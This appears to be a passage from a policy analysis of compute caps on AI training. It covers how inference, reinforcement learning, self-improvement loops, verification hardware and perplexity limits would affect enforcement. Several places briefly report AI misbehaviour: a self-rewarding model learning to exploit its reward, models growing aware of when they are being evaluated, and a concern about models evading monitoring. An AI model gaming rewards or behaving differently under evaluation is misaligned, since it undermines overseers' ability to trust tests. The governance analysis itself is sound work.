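Developers can also do this with someone else's published model. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and reports that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was Kimi's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Kimi's developer. A state without a frontier laboratory could do the same, but the draft's post-training limit would stop it long before it used that much compute.

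The limit might also constrain a new model trained under the cap. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of total training compute to use for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. If those shares applied to a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the best reinforcement learning run would take 2.5 to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, several times the limit. This is only a rough guide, because the models in the study are so small.

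A run at the limit is a small job for a large serving cluster. At 5–20% of peak speed, the range Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's Horinger campus could do 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning in 1 to 3.5 hours.

### Does training lock in the gains from inference?

Training a model to do better without extra inference seems to take a lot of compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* analyses OpenAI's published results and finds that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A developer who had used 10¹⁹ FLOP could make one 10,000-fold increase before reaching the draft's limit. Ord thinks the impressive early gains came from starting at a very low base.

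In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from each long attempt at a task. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord considers tasks that take a model over a million tokens and end in success or failure. The result gives the model at most one bit of information, while in pretraining it can learn from every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

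A reply from Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it points out that data on reinforcement learning is thin and that methods have probably improved a good deal since OpenAI's o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. This last point matters more than efficiency for a capped state, because heavy inference fails on tasks beyond a model's reach.

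### Evidence on the cycle in language models

Ord is unsure whether the full cycle would work for language models. It might level off quickly, need a larger model at each step, take too many rounds or require years of engineering. It might also work only in some fields, such as mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, no leading laboratory had visibly succeeded with it, which Ord takes as a reason for doubt, though OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to train o3.

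Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious challenge to training thresholds than heavy inference on users' tasks. As models become smaller and cheaper to run, large amounts of high-quality reasoning text are becoming affordable. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the cycle are in place, though the data cannot show whether any laboratory is running it. The preconditions are weak evidence that one is, since a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also build small, efficient models.

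Direct experiments have mostly found gains that fade. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested the cycle under nearly ideal conditions. A 4-billion-parameter model saw examples of a text transformation and had to write a program that performed it, and an exact checker tested the program. The model then trained on its own correct programs, and the process repeated. The trained model solved more tasks than the original when each had 8 attempts per task, but with 64 attempts the original solved more in all four repetitions of the experiment. Training had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but had not expanded the set of tasks it could solve.

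This would still be useful to a state, because a model that needs 8 attempts takes much less compute to serve than one that needs 64, but it would not turn a capped model into a frontier one. Strozzi also discusses a contrary result, in which much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks let a model solve problems that the original never solved. Strozzi's experiment ran for only a few rounds and did not encourage the model to explore, so it does not rule this out.

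With other methods, gains have stalled or reversed. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a small model on its own answers to medical questions for five rounds. With two established methods, accuracy rose and then fell, perhaps because the model trained too much on easy questions. With a new method that collected harder examples, accuracy kept rising, but by less each round. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that rewards itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers improves at first, then learns to exploit the reward, and its performance suddenly collapses. The survey also finds that simply pretraining on a model's own text does not improve language models of realistic size. The reported gains depend on how people prompt the model and filter its output.

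Some recent results are much better. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of the same model. One attempted a problem, while the other was given the correct solution and guided the attempt token by token. Earlier work had kept the guiding copy fixed, but this paper updated it after every round. Qwen3-8B averaged 66% on four sets of competition mathematics, about 36 percentage points more than with a fixed guide. However, the method needed 14,717 problems with known solutions, which a state would not have for questions nobody has answered. The model also ran in a mode without long reasoning, so training may partly have brought out abilities it already had.

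In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a way to train a model on problems it cannot yet solve. Their method splits a hard problem into easier ones, combines the model's answers to those, and trains the model to solve the whole problem directly. A tiny model that could add numbers of 3 to 7 digits learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits. Another, which started with single rooms, learned to find routes through 13 connected rooms. Models trained instead on their own direct answers to the harder problems improved little or not at all on these two tasks.

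The quality of the starting model made a large difference. A model that got 99.4% of single rooms right ended with an average accuracy of 81% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19%. Errors compound when the method joins answers. If the errors are independent, a route made from 13 single-room answers is right about 92% of the time for the first model and 5% for the second. A state with a weak model would therefore produce much worse training data.

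The method also failed on patterns absent from its training data, even when all the data was correct. Shin and colleagues also improved their models at writing short programs and answering multi-step questions, but people had supplied the rules for splitting and combining the problems. In these experiments, the cycle worked best when it had something more reliable than the model to draw on, such as an exact checker, known solutions or a sound way to divide the work. A state could use it to make its models cheaper and more dependable in fields where such help exists. The experiments give little evidence that a model could improve across general work the way AlphaGo Zero improved at Go.

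### What a post-training cap would have to count

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into making attempts, scoring them and updating the model. A cap has to specify which of these it covers. The choice matters little if the software trains on everything it generates, but a great deal if it trains on only a small fraction. The table uses the same three-to-one ratio of training compute to generation compute per token, and leaves out scoring.

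| Tokens generated for each token used in training | Generation's share of FLOP | Total FLOP when updates alone reach 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 77% | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 97% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

If the cap counted only updates, a developer who kept one generated token in 100 could use 34 times the nominal compute limit. Horinger could generate that much text in a little over a day. If the cap also counted attempts, the same project would have to be one thirty-fourth the size. Scoring attempts with a reward model as large as the model in training roughly doubles the compute for each one.

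According to Ord, the EU's AI Act already counts inference during training as training compute. This is easy to apply when a developer generates text for a particular run, but harder when the developer trains on the best answers a cluster previously generated for ordinary users. Counting that compute would require records of where the training data came from. Excluding it would let developers train on the output of a national serving system without counting the compute used to produce it. Regulators would also have to decide whether successive rounds count as one run, since a cycle like AlphaGo Zero's could consist of a thousand small rounds.

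Test-time training raises a similar question because its changes to the model's parameters last for only one task. The ARC experiments used up to half an hour on one chip per puzzle, or at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A service could do this without limit if the rule counts each puzzle as a separate run, but it would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 190,000 puzzles if the rule adds them together. One argument for classing the work as inference is that the state has the same model as before once the changes are discarded. A developer who kept the changes from one task to the next would be training a new model.

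### How inspectors could tell serving from training

A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), lists how computing is divided between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it generates attempts with the same software that serves users. Gholipour and colleagues note, however, that reinforcement learning uses these attempts to update the model and must then send the new parameters to the inference chips, whereas ordinary serving can use the same parameters for months.

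*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that measurements such as power draw may distinguish AI development from deployment. It also recommends cameras in data centres, checks on building designs and inspections for undeclared clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that equipment allowing traffic between chips in only one direction could help restrict them to inference, because data moves forward through a model's layers during inference, while training also sends corrections backward. This would probably require custom hardware. The paper also says that traffic within a single server may be a poor way to tell training from inference, because both use it heavily, and gives a low rating to judging a workload by its number of chips.

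A more demanding approach checks the computation itself. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a data centre keeps a tamper-evident record of its work, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts on equipment they trust. The records could link each use of a model to a chip and time, and show whether the work was inference or training and whether the model was on an approved list. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about the same design, argues that totals such as the share of compute used for training reveal too little on their own. To find out whether a cluster's output had become training data, inspectors would also have to examine the data where training happens, which the MIRI draft already requires developers to declare for runs above 10²² FLOP.

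The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way to do this would require special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by all parties, where inspectors could check the work without exposing confidential data.

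## How should a limit on training take inference into account?

A training cap limits capability only to the extent that training compute predicts what a model can do. Ord thinks heavy use of inference weakens that prediction but doesn't make thresholds useless, because models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still rely on large amounts of compute. Some strong systems could still fall below a threshold. Ord suspects that OpenAI's deep research, a tool built on o3, may have outperformed a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP even though its own training used less than that.

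Ruiloba Portilla has more confidence in thresholds. The plateaus in the published results suggest that each amount of training compute puts a ceiling on what inference can achieve, and regulators could keep their thresholds if they adjusted them for the gains below that ceiling. Ruiloba Portilla leaves open how large the adjustment should be. There are too few data to show whether the exchange rate is changing, and they don't cover repeated attempts, which might raise the ceiling.

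Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules about models work less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", which don't depend on a better base model. They count inference, better software around the model, and access to restricted assets among these gains. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 while cutting its cost is one example, and a rule that counted both training and inference would not have covered it.

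### Three gaps and three reforms

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes three gaps in rules that regulate only the trained model:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can stay below a training threshold and reach frontier capability through inference.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test at one inference budget doesn't show what the model will do at a larger one.
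- **Reasoning opacity:** outside auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and the reasoning that a model does show may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The main example, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP misses strong models, but weaker evidence about inference alone, because DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason.

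Caparelli Piochi proposes a reform for each gap:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model. Regulators would check this against signed specifications of the interface and detailed logs.
- Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they allow in deployment, with benchmarks designed for several budgets up to that maximum.
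- For high-risk applications, developers would keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request. They would also have to disclose design choices that make the written reasoning a less faithful record, such as letting the model do part of its reasoning without writing it down.

All three could become technical annexes to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models. Ord notes that the Code already requires developers to account for inference compute, and the annexes would specify which inference budgets to declare and test.

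A limit per call is easy to get around, because an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, each of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could still have written its 13 million tokens in 130 calls. So the declaration would have to cover whole tasks or projects. Caparelli Piochi says none of the reforms needs a research breakthrough, but adds that logs are useful only if they reflect the model's actual computation, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

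The reforms also assume that a company serves the model to other people. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own chips is both provider and user. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi proposes disclosure in the model card, a document the developer publishes with the model, but this doesn't restrict what anyone does with a copy. The reforms don't cover distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's answers. Caparelli Piochi would address that with separate rules on disclosing where training data came from.

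### A lower cap with a margin

A simpler remedy is to set the cap below the level that governments actually worry about. Suppose they want nobody to get better results than an ordinary user of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. If inference can recover r orders of magnitude of training, the cap must be

10^(24 − r) FLOP.

Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can match 3 to 10 times more pretraining, so one order of magnitude is a reasonable first margin, which puts the cap at 10²³. The table also shows larger margins, based on exchange rates measured on GPQA-Diamond and, in the last row, on Villalobos and Atkinson's figure for repeated attempts that are easy to check.

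| Training that inference can recover | Cap needed (FLOP) | Extra inference per task to reach the chosen level | Time for sixteen H100s to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | none | 2 years |
| 10× | 10²³ | 14–25 times the tokens | 10 weeks |
| 100× | 10²² | 210–630 times the tokens | 1 week |
| 1,000×, with repeated attempts | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 times the FLOP | 17 hours |

With the tenfold margin, a permitted user who needed 100,000 tokens from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need 1.4 to 2.5 million from one trained with 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model uses less computation per token, so by the square-root rule the task would take about 4.5 to 8 times as much computation. Huawei's Horinger campus could do about 155 million such tasks a day with a 90-billion-parameter model at the old cap, but only 19 to 35 million with a model at the new cap.

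Some users couldn't recover the lost performance by using more inference. In AISI's tests, answers to medical questions stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so a hospital would be left with a worse model. A government would set the margin to cover mathematics and hacking, where inference helps most, but the most lasting harm would be to work that gains little from it.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored because they would take two years to reach the cap, as the table's first row shows. Keeping that delay with a cap of 10²³ FLOP would mean lowering the threshold for monitoring to one or two chips, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and small companies.

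Existing models weaken the margin further. If inference can make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, gpt-oss-120b already performs like a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a cap on new training would not change that. The margin would mainly hold back new models that used better algorithms, and if algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, they would use up a tenfold margin in a little over two years.

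### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord also mentions the option of keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one for models post-trained for heavy inference. Ord's example uses 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty like the MIRI draft might use 10²⁴ and 10²³. Developers of translation or weather models could then train up to the higher limit, while a new model like DeepSeek-R1 would have to stay below the lower one.

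Ord objects that this blurs the clear line that makes thresholds useful. It would also be very easy to evade. A state could train an ordinary language model up to the higher limit in front of inspectors and teach it to reason afterwards. For a model with 90 billion parameters, the short training that Sukthanker and Cameron used to teach models to reason would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in less than an hour. A state could also use repeated attempts without teaching the model to reason at all. Inspectors would therefore have to apply the lower limit to every general language model, and the higher one would help only developers of specialised systems.

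### Capability tests at large budgets

Capability tests detect gains from any source, including inference and better harnesses. Ord suggests that regulators rely on them more and assume a large inference budget, since small budgets hide capability, as AISI found. California's SB 53 does not let regulators rely on such tests, but the EU's AI Act does, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

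Tests are cheap at the budgets AISI uses but expensive at the scale a state could afford. At about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote 130 billion tokens in one attempt at one problem, which would cost $5.2 million at $40 per million tokens. Testers would have to extrapolate across a 2,600-fold gap in token budget. That is fairly safe for a model whose scores have levelled off, but not for one that is still improving at the largest budget tested.

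Developers and public institutes such as AISI would do most of the testing, and ordinary users would notice only if a model failed. But a test can't prevent anyone from creating the model, and if the developer has already published the parameters, a bad result comes too late. Testers would also have to repeat their tests whenever someone found a better harness. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which would make good results less reassuring.

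A developer can also avoid some tests by keeping its best model for internal use, because the AI Act's duties begin only when a model goes on the EU market. Ord therefore sees great value in requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them. A treaty would need a similar duty for governments, whose most important models might never go on sale.

### Reporting on large serving clusters

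Regulators could instead watch the inference itself. Ord warns that this will become harder as inference spreads over many sites and providers, which weakens customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at least know where the large clusters were.

A limit on a cluster's total computation would restrict the wrong users, because a popular chatbot service can use more computation than a large research project. On the frontier model assumed earlier, a project as large as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, and a chatbot service with 20 million users would use more than that every day.

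A duty to report single large jobs would separate the two better. A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, for example, equals 2.5 billion tokens on that model. It would exempt office tasks that use a hundred times the usual compute, and even agent runs of 50 million tokens, but it would catch a Navier–Stokes effort. However, an operator can split a job. Each of the 10,000 agents used only about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so inspectors would have to know which agents were working together. A commercial provider can group work by customer. When a state runs its own cluster, tamper-evident records can prove how much computation ran but not what it was for, so foreign inspectors would have to look at the content of the work, which may include weapons research or intelligence.

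A narrower approach restricts how new models may be used. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, during which nobody could use a much stronger new model to improve later frontier models. Anthropic is starting with a 14-day trial. The waiting period would slow the cycle in which models help build their successors without affecting ordinary customers, but it would not limit a state's heavy use of its older models.

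### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 would limit capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends perplexity as a measure that laboratories could share. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible next token in text it has not seen before. Log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.70 to 50%.

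According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months.

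In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days after Pachocki's post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, and that the suggested measure is Pachocki's.

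Perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap in FLOP because it reflects improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to compute alone for this reason. A state that learned to train a much better model with 10²⁴ FLOP would comply with the MIRI cap but could violate a perplexity limit.

A limit on perplexity does not capture gains made during inference. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. Laboratories measure perplexity on the base model, before reinforcement learning and before anyone uses it, so the figure is the same whether the finished system writes a thousand tokens or a hundred billion. A state could therefore stay at the limit and increase inference as far as its chips allowed.

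Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the comparison behind the main objection, with scores from an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
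| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. But o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, so the scores don't separate the effect of training from the effect of inference.

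Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If governments or companies limited only pretraining, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

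In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would still allow. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index from their release dates and their base models' perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov doubts, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The gains at fixed perplexity came from outside pretraining, including the longer reasoning that a capped state would rely on.

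Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still support a limit as one part of a wider scheme. As an extreme example of gaming, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be highly capable. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They also warn that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended.

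Comparing companies' perplexity fairly also takes some care. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company also uses its own test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable for now. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. Under a treaty, that third party would also need access to every country's base models.

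### What a state would keep and give up

The table takes the position of a state that has large serving clusters and a strong model from before the agreement.

| Design | It could keep | It would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap alone | Unlimited inference on its old models | Larger new models |
| Cap ten times lower | The same | Most new language models, and private use of all but a few chips |
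| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Larger new models for specialised uses | New reasoning models above the lower limit, and secrecy about post-training |
| Tests at large budgets | Any model that passes, however it was made | Models that fail, and secrecy about its best ones |
| Reports on large jobs | All its inference, unless a limit follows | Secrecy about its largest research and security projects |
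| Perplexity limit | Unlimited inference and reinforcement learning | Better pretraining, even with cheaper methods |

Each design's appeal to a state depends on how many chips the state has. At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly eight times as much AI computing power as was located in China. Under a training cap alone, two countries with equally good models would compete on inference, and the one with more chips would have the advantage. China would therefore have a reason to ask for limits on very large jobs, which the United States would have a reason to resist.

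A country with few chips would suffer most from a lower cap, because its new models would be weaker and it could not run much extra inference to make up for them. Reporting would burden it less, because it would have few large projects to report. One project the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, at a hundredfold premium, would occupy Germany's JUPITER for about six days.
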